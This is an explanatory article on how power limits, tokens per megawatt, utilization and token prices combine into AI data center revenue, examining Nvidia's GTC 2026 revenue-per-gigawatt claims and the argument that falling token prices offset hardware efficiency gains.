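# Tokens per megawatt as a limit on the revenue of AI data centers

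## How power, token output and price combine into revenue

Tokens per megawatt measures how much output an AI data center gets from its electricity supply. Companies sell the output of AI models by the token, a small unit of text, and a data center can usually draw only as much power as its grid connection allows. Multiplying the number of tokens that the available power can produce by the price per token gives an estimate of the most the site can earn. In *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt*, the AI chipmaker Nvidia uses this calculation to argue that more efficient hardware brings its buyers more income. Estimates can differ several-fold because people often mean different things by a token, a megawatt or revenue.

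### Tokens, megawatts and the grid connection

A language model splits text into tokens before processing it. In English a token is roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, although two models can count the same text differently. Input tokens are the text a customer supplies. Some are cached, meaning the system reuses work it has already done on them, and these often cost less. Output tokens are what the model generates, including "reasoning" tokens that the customer pays for but does not see in the answer.

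Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. Training, which builds or improves the model, uses the same kind of hardware and power but produces no tokens for sale.

A megawatt is one million watts, a rate of one million joules of energy per second, and a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts. A megawatt-hour is the amount of energy that one megawatt delivers in an hour. *Measuring electricity*, by the US Energy Information Administration, makes the same distinction between power at a given moment and electricity used over time. A site that draws one megawatt all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours. The megawatt-hours largely determine its energy bill, while the megawatts limit how many computers it can run at once.

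The number of megawatts is hard to change quickly. *Speed to Power*, a Berkeley Lab report (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), describes the usual US arrangement, called firm service. The utility studies how much generating and line capacity it needs to meet a new customer's expected demand in every hour of the year, and builds whatever is missing. The study covers a particular level of demand, so a customer that later wants much more power may have to wait for new studies and equipment. One transmission company cited in the report expects its studies to take 6 to 18 months and any line extension to take 18 to 60 months. Generating power on site can also take years. Some grid operators are working on faster connections for customers who accept cuts to their power when the grid is strained. For such a site, the revenue calculation must use the average power available over the year.

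### The formula and its factors

For a site that sells tokens, the calculation is:

**annual revenue = megawatts × tokens per second per megawatt × seconds in a year × utilization × blended price per token**

A year has 31,536,000 seconds. Prices normally come per million tokens, so the last factor is that price divided by a million.

The first three factors determine how many tokens the site could make. The other two depend on customers, and a company can have plenty of computing power but little demand for it. The essay *AI economics* similarly separates supply, which it measures in tokens per watt-year, from demand, which covers price, utilization and the mix of paying and free users.

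*Tokens per second per megawatt* measures energy efficiency. A watt is a joule per second, so the seconds cancel, leaving tokens per unit of energy. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Where Do the Joules Go?* that throughput per watt is the inverse of energy per token. A system that produces 300,000 tokens a second from one megawatt uses about 3.3 joules per token.

*Utilization* is the share of possible output that the site produces and sells. It stays below 1 because requests arrive unevenly, the system cannot always group them well, and operators keep some capacity in reserve. The paper *Position* (2026), which argues for treating inference as the production of tokens from energy, gives an observed range of 0.3 to 0.7. Low utilization cuts revenue in proportion but cuts the electricity bill by a smaller proportion, because chips draw some power even when lightly used.

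*Blended price* is the average revenue per million tokens across all the tokens a site processes. In *What is a Megawatt Worth?*, Dborin calculates revenue by multiplying the numbers of uncached input, cached input and output tokens by their respective prices and adding the results. Suppose that, of every million tokens, 900,000 are cached input at $0.40 per million, 80,000 are uncached input at $4 and 20,000 are output at $16. They bring in $0.36, $0.32 and $0.32, so the blended price is $1, one-sixteenth of the output price. If a tenth of the traffic, with the same mix, comes from free users, the blended price drops to $0.90.

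The price and the token count have to cover the same tokens. With the mix above, multiplying all tokens by the $16 output price would overstate revenue 16-fold. Published measurements differ in which tokens they count. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) examines a test in which each request has about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The published results count only the output tokens. Counting all tokens would give a figure nine times as high for the same machine doing the same work.

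### IT power and facility power

A data center uses some of its electricity for cooling and loses some in converting and distributing it. Facility power is everything the site draws, and IT power is the part that reaches the computers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. *Position* puts the industry average at about 1.56 and the best sites just under 1.1.

A grid connection limits a data center's peak draw, so computing capacity depends on the ratio of total power to computer power at peak load. This ratio is somewhat higher than the yearly average because cooling needs the most power on hot days. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of large AI data centers assumes a peak ratio of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators, unless there is better evidence. With a 100-megawatt connection, the computers can therefore draw about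 83 megawatts at a ratio of 1.2 and 71 at 1.4. NVIDIA describes a larger gap, with up to 40% of the power at gigawatt scale not reaching computation, but it attributes this to overprovisioning as well as cooling.

The same hardware has two efficiency figures, one per megawatt of IT power and one per megawatt of facility power. If it makes 300,000 tokens a second per megawatt of IT power and the ratio of facility power to IT power is 1.25, it makes 240,000 per megawatt of facility power. Either figure works in the formula if the site's power is measured on the same basis. *Tokens per megawatt*, a glossary entry from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, defines the measure using all the utility power set aside for the system, including cooling and power delivery. Subtracting cooling again from a figure on that basis counts the overhead twice.

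It is easy to overestimate how many racks a megawatt can power by treating facility power as IT power. Dborin fits about seven racks of 143 kilowatts each into a megawatt. If the 143 kilowatts cover only the rack, this is correct for a megawatt of IT power. But if the facility draws 1.25 times as much power as its IT equipment, a megawatt of facility power is enough for only between five and six racks.

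The cost per gigawatt also depends on whether it is measured by IT power or facility power. Epoch AI estimates that building and equipping a data center costs $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, but typically $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power for the same data center. Companies often don't say which measure they are using. In *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI had to estimate the probability that OpenAI's published power figures referred to IT power, and put it at 90%.

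### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, one megawatt of IT power processes 300,000 tokens a second, input and output combined, at a blended price of $1 per million tokens. At full utilization, that comes to about 9.46 trillion tokens and $9.5 million in revenue a year. At 60% utilization, annual revenue is about $5.7 million.

A gigawatt on the same terms earns $9.5 billion at full use and $5.7 billion at 60% use, 1,000 times as much as a megawatt.

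The table changes one or two factors at a time and keeps utilization at 60%.

| Case | Tokens per second per megawatt | Blended price per million tokens | Share of power used for inference | Annual revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 300,000 | $1.00 | 100% | $5.7 billion |
| Output doubles | 600,000 | $1.00 | 100% | $11.4 billion |
| Output doubles and price halves | 600,000 | $0.50 | 100% | $5.7 billion |
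| Half the power goes to training | 300,000 | $1.00 | 50% | $2.8 billion |
| Gigawatt of facility power, ratio of 1.25 | 240,000 | $1.00 | 100% | $4.5 billion |

If a site's token output doubles and the price per token halves, its revenue stays the same. Better hardware raises revenue per megawatt only if output grows by a larger factor than the price falls.

Training matters because AI developers use the same fleet of chips to train models and to serve customers. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) estimates that training takes 30% to 40% of AI electricity, a share that declines as inference grows. At those shares, the starting case would earn between $3.4 billion and $4.0 billion per gigawatt. Training may well pay for itself later by producing a better model that can be sold at a higher price. But the power used for training generates no token revenue that year, so the formula should count only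 the megawatts used to serve customers.

### In what sense this is a ceiling

At 100% utilization, the formula gives the most a site can earn with a given chip, software, model and price. This limit is less fixed than the grid connection, because an operator can raise it without new power and a fall in prices can lower it overnight.

Chung and colleagues ran 46 models on two generations of Nvidia chips, the H100 and the newer B200, and measured the energy that the chips used. When language models were held to the same response times, the B200 used less energy per token in 88% of comparisons, with a median reduction of 35%. A reduction of that size means about 54% more tokens per joule, counting only the energy used by the chips. When responses had to be fast, however, a pair of H100s sometimes used less energy per token than a single B200.

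How an operator runs a chip can matter more than the choice of chip. Systems process many requests together in a batch, and Chung and colleagues found that larger batches could cut energy per token by a factor of three to five, but made each user wait longer for each token. Ibarra and colleagues report the same trade-off in early results from Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to the generation that includes the B200. A megawatt produced 96,446 output tokens a second when each user received 300 tokens a second, but 70,703 when each user received 350. A figure for tokens per megawatt therefore means little without the speed at which users received them. An operator may still prefer the faster setting if customers pay enough extra for speed.

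Tokens per megawatt also depend on the task. On one B200 GPU, the model Qwen 3 32B used 0.151 joules per token in ordinary conversation and 0.312 when reasoning through science problems, each at the largest batch that the GPU's memory allowed. The reasoning answers were longer and took up more memory, so fewer requests fitted into a batch. If a site's customers switched from conversation to this kind of reasoning, its tokens per megawatt would fall by about half with the same equipment, and each answer would require about eleven times as many tokens.

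There is a further condition, which *Position* sets out in mathematical form. Its token rate is

min(K / c, P / e) × U

where K is the computing speed that the chips achieve, c is the computation that each token needs, P is IT power, e is the energy that each token needs and U is utilization. The first term is how fast the chips could make tokens if power were unlimited, and the second is how fast the power supply would let them. Output follows whichever is smaller. The revenue formula uses only the second, so it gives the right answer only where power is the scarcer input. If the megawatt in the worked example had chips for only 250,000 tokens a second, it would make 250,000, and extra power would add nothing.

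*Position* determines which input is scarce by comparing P / K, the power available per unit of computing speed, with e / c, the energy the work needs per operation. Power is scarce when P / K is lower than e / c. The result depends on how one measures K. The same site can look short of power if K is the peak speed on a chip's data sheet, but short of computing capacity if K is the speed reached in practice, which is the measure *Position* recommends.

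### Three quantities called revenue per gigawatt

"Revenue per gigawatt" can refer to three different payments. Hardware sales per gigawatt are the one-time payment a chip supplier receives for equipping a gigawatt of data center. The compute rental price is the amount the data center's operator charges a tenant each year for working hardware. Lab revenue per gigawatt is an AI developer's annual revenue from customers for each gigawatt it uses. The formula above estimates lab revenue per gigawatt, to the extent that the developer's income comes from tokens.

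Customers pay the AI developer, which uses much of that money to pay the data center operator, which in turn pays the chip supplier. Adding these payments together therefore counts some dollars two or three times. According to Epoch AI, cloud companies own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so the rental price is revenue for the cloud company and a cost for the developer.

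Comparing the revenues of suppliers, operators and developers directly is also misleading, because they cover different periods. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a supplier receives a single payment of $25 billion for equipping a gigawatt, the operator rents it out for $7 billion a year, and the developer earns the $9.5 billion a year of the worked example at full use. The supplier's payment is more than twice the developer's annual revenue, but spread over a five-year hardware life it comes to $5 billion a year, less than the operator receives and about half of what the developer earns. Bajarin (2026), in *Gigawattonomics*, keeps these kinds of revenue separate because each has its own duration and costs.

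The developer, operator and supplier also bear different risks. If utilization drops to 60%, the developer's revenue falls to $5.7 billion, while a fixed rental contract still costs it $7 billion. The operator's revenue does not change, and the supplier already has its money. A high rental price is therefore weak evidence that the tokens earn enough to cover it.

Dborin estimates that selling tokens from open models typically brings in 3 to 10 times the market rent of the same hardware, so token revenue greatly overstates what a landlord could earn in rent. The estimate assumes that every token is sold, with sales spread evenly through the year, and Dborin considers selling tokens harder than producing them.

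An AI developer's reported revenue depends partly on how it accounts for sales of its models through cloud companies. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic counts all of these sales as revenue, pays for the computing capacity and records the cloud company's share as an expense. Before 2026, OpenAI counted only its share of the sales made through Microsoft and did not pay for the capacity. The two methods give different figures for both revenue and the gigawatts it is divided by, so two developers with identical businesses could report different revenue per gigawatt.

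## The case that efficiency sets revenue once power is fixed

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that when a site cannot get more power, its hardware's efficiency determines its revenue. Nvidia was already linking efficiency to revenue on its August 2025 earnings call, reposted as *nvidia earnings call transcript q2 2026* (2025). It told investors that its GB300 system is 50 times as energy-efficient per token as Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, and that $3 million spent on the similar GB200 can generate $30 million in token revenue. Both systems are racks of 72 chips from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper.

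Huang presented the full argument in his March 2026 keynote at GTC, NVIDIA's annual conference (NVIDIA, 2026). "A one gigawatt factory will never become two," he said, using "factory" for a data center that makes tokens. The owner can then raise output only by getting more tokens from each watt. Huang predicted that every chief executive would track tokens per watt, because the hardware a company installs this year determines its revenue next year.

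He also argued that a chip with the wrong design is too expensive even if it is free, because the owner still has to pay for the site. He estimated that a site with no computers in it costs about $40 billion per gigawatt over 15 years. His later figures, from NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), imply a smaller cost. A complete gigawatt costs $60 billion, of which $40 billion goes to Nvidia and $20 billion to everything else. With free chips, a complete gigawatt would cost a third as much, so its capital cost per token would be higher only if those chips made less than a third as many tokens as Nvidia's.

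Where power is scarce, a less efficient chip also reduces sales. Nvidia hardware that costs $40 billion works out to $8 billion a year over five years. A free chip that produces half the output from the same power saves that $8 billion but loses half the revenue. Ignoring running costs, the free chip is the worse choice only if the Nvidia site would earn more than $16 billion a year, so Huang's claim about free chips depends on how much a gigawatt earns. The worked example above earned $5.7 billion at 60% utilization, while Nvidia estimates $150 billion for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell.

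A site's usable power can also increase without a larger grid connection. In the same keynote, Huang said that better coordination of power and cooling could recover "a factor of two". NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* credits the company's power-management software with a smaller gain of up to 40% more chips on the same power.

### The GTC 2026 calculation

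Huang started from a graph of how many tokens a system makes for a given amount of power (vertical axis) against how fast each user receives them (horizontal axis). The curve slopes down because faster service requires smaller batches. Better hardware moves the curve up and to the right.

He then divided the curve into price tiers, reasoning that customers will pay more for faster tokens from larger models that accept longer inputs. NVIDIA lists the assumptions on its product page for the Groq 3 LPX, an add-on system for Vera Rubin. Cached context is text that the model has already processed and keeps in memory.

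| Tier | Price per million tokens | Model assumed | Cached context, tokens | Share of power in Huang's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Qwen-3, 235 billion parameters | 32,000 | 25% |
| Medium | $3 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 128,000 | 25% |
| High | $6 | GPT-MoE, 2 trillion | 128,000 | 25% |
| Premium | $45 | GPT-MoE, 2 trillion | 400,000 | 25% |
| Ultra | $150 | GPT-MoE, 2 trillion | 400,000 | none |

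The premium and ultra tiers have the same model and the same context, so the jump from $45 to $150 pays for speed alone.

Revenue is the formula from the previous section, applied to each tier and added up:

**annual revenue = seconds in a year × sum over tiers of (megawatts in the tier × tokens per second per megawatt at that tier's speed × price per token)**

The free tier attracts customers but adds no revenue. Huang calculated that Vera Rubin earns five times as much as Blackwell from the same gigawatt. His slide showed $30 billion a year for Blackwell and $150 billion for Vera Rubin, according to *GTC 2026 recap* (Lockwood, 2026), a critical account of the conference by a writer on computing infrastructure.

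The fivefold result is an average of the gains at each tier, weighted by Blackwell's revenue there. Huang said the gain at the most valuable tier was tenfold. If output at the other paid tiers only doubled, for instance, the top tier would have to supply three-eighths of Blackwell's revenue for the overall gain to be fivefold. A site that sells mostly cheaper tokens would gain less. The calculation also uses the same price at each tier for both generations.

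Huang also gave an output figure, but the transcript is garbled there. It most likely means a rise from 2 million to 700 million tokens a second per gigawatt, or 350-fold, in two years. At 700 million a second, a gigawatt produces about 22 quadrillion tokens a year, so $150 billion of revenue is about $6.80 per million tokens. That is plausible for this mix of tiers because the slower, cheaper tiers produce more tokens. The average would be $13.50 per million if every tier produced the same number.

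The two figures may describe different hardware. The $150 billion is for Vera Rubin without Groq chips, but Huang gave the 700 million while presenting the full platform, which includes them. Nvidia projects ten times the revenue for the full platform. If the comparison is with Blackwell, that means $300 billion a year, or $13.60 per million tokens. However, the 700 million may also exclude Groq, because 350 is the product of two gains that Huang had given for valuable tiers without it, 35-fold from Hopper to Blackwell and tenfold from Blackwell to Vera Rubin. The $6.80 is therefore a check on the order of magnitude, not an Nvidia price forecast.

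### The further gain from Groq hardware

At very high speeds, Vera Rubin doesn't have enough memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read the model from memory. Huang said it could not reach 1,000 tokens a second per user. Nvidia licensed technology from the chip company Groq to fill this gap. A Groq chip has only 500 megabytes of memory, against 288 gigabytes for a Rubin chip, but it can read that memory much faster. When used together, Rubin chips hold the long context and Groq chips do part of the computation for each new token.

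Huang claimed that this pairing increases throughput at the most valuable tier 35-fold. He recommended Groq hardware for about a quarter of a data center that does a lot of coding or other high-value work, and none for a site that mainly needs high throughput.

The extra revenue requires customers who will buy very expensive tokens. Huang's example was a researcher who uses 50 million tokens a day at $150 per million, which he called "not even a thing" for a research team. That comes to $7,500 a day, or about $1.9 million over 250 working days.

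NVIDIA announced on August 24, 2026 that the Groq system was in full production. NVIDIA reports that the system produced 3,431 tokens a second with 100,000 tokens of context in a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The test confirms the speed only on Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion parameters, and it did not measure throughput per megawatt. NVIDIA's result for a 2-trillion-parameter model on the combined system is still a projection. Many large models use only some of their parts, called experts, for each token. When the experts are spread across Groq chips, Lockwood expects a significant fraction of each rack to sit idle at any moment, but he thinks this would hardly affect throughput per megawatt because the racks draw little power.

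### Measured gains per megawatt

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, a set of tests that compares AI hardware at different speeds per user. Nvidia quotes InferenceX results for Blackwell. It has tested Vera Rubin on the related AgentX workload, which is made from recorded sessions of AI coding agents. All the ratios below are per watt or per megawatt, not per chip, and each is the highest that Nvidia reports.

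| Comparison | Model and workload | Gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 over Hopper | DeepSeek-R1 | up to 50× | InferenceX, quoted by Nvidia |
| GB300 over Hopper | DeepSeek V4 Pro | up to 25× | InferenceX, quoted by Nvidia |
| GB300 over Hopper | GLM5.1 | up to 20× | InferenceX, quoted by Nvidia |
| GB300 over Hopper | Kimi K2.6 | up to 10× | InferenceX, quoted by Nvidia |
| GB300 over Hopper | DeepSeek V4 Pro, coding agents | up to 15× | AgentX, quoted by Nvidia |
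| Vera Rubin over Blackwell | Kimi K2, 32,000 tokens in and 8,000 out | up to 10× | Nvidia's claim, March 2026 |
| Vera Rubin over GB300 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, coding agents | up to 30× | Nvidia's measurement, August 2026 |

Nvidia's headline claim for Vera Rubin was still tenfold in July 2026, when *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) reported it. A month later, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) gave Nvidia's own measurement of 30, which SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed. On the earnings call two days later, Nvidia gave the figure as 30, without the "up to".

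These maximums can be far above the typical gain. In the tests by Chung and colleagues described earlier, the median gain from the H100 to the B200 was about 1.5-fold, though those tests did not cover large models on 72-chip racks. The median also includes cases where new hardware helps little, whereas an "up to" figure is the best point on the curve.

That best point tends to lie near the highest speed the old system can reach, where its output falls sharply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old system makes 300,000 tokens a second per megawatt at low speed and a new one makes 900,000, a gain of three times. Near the old system's speed limit, the old system might make only 10,000 while the new one still makes 350,000, a gain of 35 times. A site that sells slow, cheap tokens gets only the threefold gain. Huang's calculation weights the high-speed gains heavily because it assigns the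 highest prices to tokens sold at those speeds.

Some of the gain comes from number formats and software. Hopper introduced hardware for 8-bit numbers, and Blackwell added a 4-bit format that stores models in less memory. Nvidia says the smaller format does not reduce output quality. It also says software raised performance per watt on DeepSeek V4 by up to five times in a month. Huang's keynote showed software updates raising average speed on the same system from about 700 to nearly 5,000 tokens a second. An owner can therefore raise revenue per megawatt without buying new chips, as long as the software still has room to improve.

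The early Vera Rubin results that Ibarra and colleagues examined allow a rough test of the revenue claim, though the inputs were far shorter than Nvidia assumes for its premium tier. The higher of the two rates given earlier, 96,446 output tokens a second per megawatt, comes to about 3 trillion tokens per megawatt in a year of full use. At Nvidia's high-tier price of $6 per million tokens, that output would earn $18 billion per gigawatt. At the premium price of $45, it would earn $137 billion. At roughly this throughput, revenue could come near $150 billion only if customers bought almost all of the output at premium prices.

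### Costs and delays that the calculation leaves out

Lockwood first objects that revenue per gigawatt leaves out the cost of building the site. He started from a 450-megawatt Microsoft data center that cost $3.3 billion, allowed for higher memory prices, and arrived at about $10 billion per gigawatt. That would equal a third of Blackwell's supposed revenue for one year.

His estimate now looks much too low, which strengthens the objection. 卜 reports in *英伟达数据中心成本大涨，这笔账对科技巨头还划算吗?* that in June 2026 the brokerage Bernstein put the cost at about $40.5 billion for Blackwell and $47 billion for Vera Rubin. Huang's figure is $60 billion. At Bernstein's cost, a Blackwell site would need 16 months of full use at $30 billion a year to recover its construction cost, before any running costs. But Lockwood also guessed that Vera Rubin might cost nearly five times as much per watt as Blackwell, which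 would have absorbed most of the gain. Nvidia's sales per gigawatt have risen by only 60%. Electricity costs much less, about $850 million a year by his estimate.

He also objects that the calculation assumes full utilization all year. At the observed utilization of 30% to 70% given earlier, the $150 billion falls to between $45 billion and $105 billion.

Depreciation could reduce revenue even more. Lockwood cites an analysis in which the value of a chip's computing time falls by 70% to 80% in two years. A 75% fall over two years means the value halves each year, so a site that earns $150 billion in its first year would earn about $290 billion over five, instead of $750 billion. Huang disputes that older chips lose their value so quickly. He said in March that cloud prices were rising for Ampere, a generation of chips Nvidia first shipped about six years earlier. Rising rents show that old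 chips can stay useful during a shortage, though the increases may not last once supply catches up.

An owner that deployed chips slowly would lose their most valuable months. Microsoft had a GB200 system running in October 2024, but OpenAI did not release a model trained on such systems until December 2025 at the earliest. Lockwood infers that new chips take about a year to start earning. The example is weak evidence about chips used for inference, because a new system can serve existing models while developers train the next one.

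The tenfold return that Nvidia advertised in August 2025, without specifying a period, looks doubtful for the same reasons. Nvidia sells about $25 billion of equipment for a gigawatt of Blackwell, so a tenfold return would be $250 billion. At $30 billion a year, earning that would take more than eight years of full use at constant prices.

Lockwood does not believe that any buyer of Vera Rubin will make $150 billion a year, but he accepts that a buyer with a choice gets better value from it than from Blackwell. He also thinks Nvidia has picked the right variables: power rather than rack space, tokens per second rather than raw arithmetic speed, and the trade-off between total output and speed per user.

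### What Nvidia itself earns per gigawatt

On the August 2026 call, Nvidia gave a second set of figures that is easy to confuse with the first: $18 billion per gigawatt for Hopper, $25 billion for Grace Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. Some commentators treat the $40 billion as yearly income. In *Adding It Up*, Collins (2026) attributes to Huang a value of $40 billion a year for a gigawatt. He finds that rental contracts of three to six months match that figure, while those of five years or longer pay between a quarter and just under half as much.

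The call transcript shows that the series measures Nvidia's hardware sales per gigawatt, which a customer pays for once per generation of equipment. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, introduced it as "our revenue opportunity", and Huang described the $40 billion as Nvidia's part of a $60 billion investment. If Huang has also valued a gigawatt at $40 billion a year, that is a different quantity.

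Nvidia now supplies more of the data center, including central processors, several kinds of networking and Groq chips, so the series does not track the price of one product.

The sales figures also let us check Nvidia's claims about cost. Cost per token is the cost of a megawatt divided by the tokens it makes. Nvidia claims that Blackwell delivers up to 50 times Hopper's throughput per megawatt at one thirty-fifth of the cost per token, which implies that a megawatt costs about 1.4 times as much. This matches Nvidia's sales per gigawatt, which rose from $18 billion to $25 billion. For Vera Rubin, Nvidia claims up to 30 times the throughput of GB300 per megawatt at one thirty-fifth of the cost per token, so a megawatt would have to cost about a seventh less. Yet Nvidia's sales per gigawatt rise by 60%, to $40 billion. Part of the difference may come from equipment that the $40 billion includes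 but the throughput test did not use. Even so, a 35-fold cut in the full cost of a token looks too high.

Nvidia has a financial interest in the argument. If its customers cannot get more power, it can increase sales at each site only by selling more equipment per gigawatt, and the promise of higher revenue gives those customers a reason to buy it. When an analyst asked whether $40 billion might become $60 billion or $80 billion, Huang replied that the perfect answer was "infinity per gigawatt". He added that customers would be happy to invest as long as productivity kept growing.

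Nvidia has also begun to take a share of rental income from some smaller cloud companies. It guarantees them a minimum revenue on part of their capacity and receives a portion of what they earn above that minimum. Kress described the result as "we get paid twice". This gives Nvidia another reason to promote high revenue per gigawatt, but it could lose money if the capacity earns less than the guaranteed amount.

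## The case that falling token prices cancel the efficiency gains

Nvidia's revenue calculation uses the same token prices for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. That is reasonable for one operator that upgrades alone, because it adds too little to the world's supply of tokens to change the market price. Doubling its output therefore roughly doubles its revenue. But Nvidia sells its new systems to all the large operators. When they all upgrade, supply grows and they have to charge less to sell the extra tokens, so some or all of the gain goes to their customers.

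Revenue per gigawatt therefore rises only if tokens per megawatt grow by a larger factor than the price per token falls. The investor Gavin Baker, among others, stated this condition in June 2026. *A Techno-Economic Framework for Cost Modeling and Revenue Opportunities* (2026), which models the sale of spare computing capacity in mobile networks, expresses it as k, the rate at which token prices fall divided by the rate at which efficiency improves. When k is 1, the two cancel, and simulated weekly revenue grows only until customers have filled the spare capacity. Revenue falls from the start when k is above 1, and is close to zero by the end of the simulation when k is 2.

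### How the result depends on elasticity

The ratio k takes the fall in prices as given, but in practice the fall depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Suppose the elasticity is a constant ε and total token output grows by a factor of g. Buyers will take all the tokens only if the price changes by a factor of g^(−1/ε), so revenue changes by a factor of g^(1 − 1/ε).

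The table applies this to a tenfold rise in tokens per megawatt. The last column assumes that the industry also doubles its total power, which makes total output 20 times as large.

| Elasticity | New price, total power unchanged | Revenue per gigawatt, total power unchanged | Revenue per gigawatt, total power doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4% of the old price | 0.37 times | 0.14 times |
| 1.0 | 10% | unchanged | 0.5 times |
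| 1.5 | 22% | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 3.0 | 46% | 4.6 times | 3.7 times |

With total power unchanged, revenue per gigawatt rises if the elasticity is above 1. If power doubles as well, the elasticity has to be above 1.3, because the new sites also add to supply.

These figures are based on the assumption that demand changes only in response to price. But a better model can also increase the amount people buy at every price. At an elasticity of 0.7 and unchanged power, demand would only have to double at each price to restore revenue to its old level.

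There is little evidence on the elasticity itself. *State of AI* (2026) analyzed 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. It found demand inelastic overall (an elasticity below 1), although some very cheap models attracted so many new uses that total consumption rose sharply. But expensive models are often better, so comparing usage across models mixes the effect of price with that of quality. Such comparisons are a poor guide to what happens when all prices fall together.

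OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, expects greater efficiency to increase consumption, an effect known as the Jevons paradox. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026), she predicts that cheaper AI will make more work worth doing and bring in more revenue, which implies a price elasticity of demand above 1 or growing demand. She also says OpenAI will pass efficiency gains on to users, so she too expects customers to pay less for the same work.

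### How fast prices are falling

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year, or 47% a quarter. The estimate is based on the cheapest way to reach each score at different dates, on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

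The analysis tracks the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score, while many customers buy newer and better models. Its 13-fold annual fall is therefore not a fall in the average token price, as TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) points out. If the average price did fall that fast, hardware could hardly keep up. The analysis also measures cost per question, which drops when a model uses fewer tokens to answer, even if each token costs the same. When the cheaper model is also smaller, it uses less computation per token, so a megawatt produces more tokens. That part of the price fall need not reduce revenue per megawatt.

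Other measures show much slower declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected about 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models. Each year, the price of the same model fell by about 10%, and prices adjusted for quality fell by about half. The price per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than token prices fell. The quality adjustment is fragile, because leaving out benchmarks whose answers may have leaked into training data changes the estimate by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a total decline of 0.73.

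*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. Only these two tiers beat the two-year halving associated with Moore's law. The decline sped up around May 2024, which the paper attributes to competition, including a price war set off by the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

List prices at the top of the market have both risen and fallen. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) gives the prices of Anthropic's Opus models and of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives the price of the newer Claude Fable 5.1. The last three rows show the hypothetical prices in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), chosen to fall within the commercial range in September 2026.

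| Model | Date | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | May and August 2025 | $15 | $75 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | $5 | $25 |
| Claude Mythos, restricted access | by May 2026 | $25 | $125 |
| Kimi K2.6, open-weight | by May 2026 | $0.95 | $4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | $10 | $50 |
| Typical frontier model | September 2026 | $5 | $30 |
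| Typical mid-tier model | September 2026 | $2 | $12 |
| Typical small model | September 2026 | $0.20 | $1.20 |

Anthropic cut the price of Opus by two-thirds in November 2025. Fable then came out at twice the reduced price.

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing provides rare evidence on the prices that customers actually pay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so this was an average price cut of about 3% in three months. That is far less than the 47% a quarter in Epoch AI's measure, although it probably leaves out customers who switched to a cheaper model whose price had not changed.

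### OpenAI's flat revenue per gigawatt

OpenAI's figures seem to support the argument that falling prices cancel efficiency gains. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) reports computing capacity of 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, and annualized revenue of $2 billion, $6 billion and just over $20 billion in the same years. Revenue per gigawatt therefore stayed at about $10 billion, although chips improved. Old hardware is unlikely to explain why it stayed flat, since OpenAI added more than two-thirds of its 2025 capacity that year.

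But a change in how OpenAI used its power could also explain the flat revenue per gigawatt. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, estimates in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* that AI labs have used about 60% of their capacity for research and training and 40% for inference. If inference had dropped from, say, 60% to 40% of OpenAI's capacity between 2023 and 2025, revenue per gigawatt of inference would have risen by half while revenue per gigawatt across the whole fleet stayed flat.

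Free users have a similar effect. AI After Hours' *OpenAI vs Anthropic* reports that only 5.5% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay, and that a third of OpenAI's inference spending brings in no revenue. If the free share grew between 2023 and 2025, it would have hidden some of the gain from better chips.

Timing is less of a problem for the trend. If the gigawatts are year-end totals, some of the capacity was too new to have earned much. But capacity roughly tripled each year, so this would lower all three figures by a similar proportion.

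Friar draws a different conclusion from the same numbers. She argues that revenue followed computing capacity because capacity was scarce, and that more of it would have brought in more customers. A company short of capacity has little need to cut prices to fill its data centers, though competitors may still force it to.

### Why Anthropic's margins rose after a price cut

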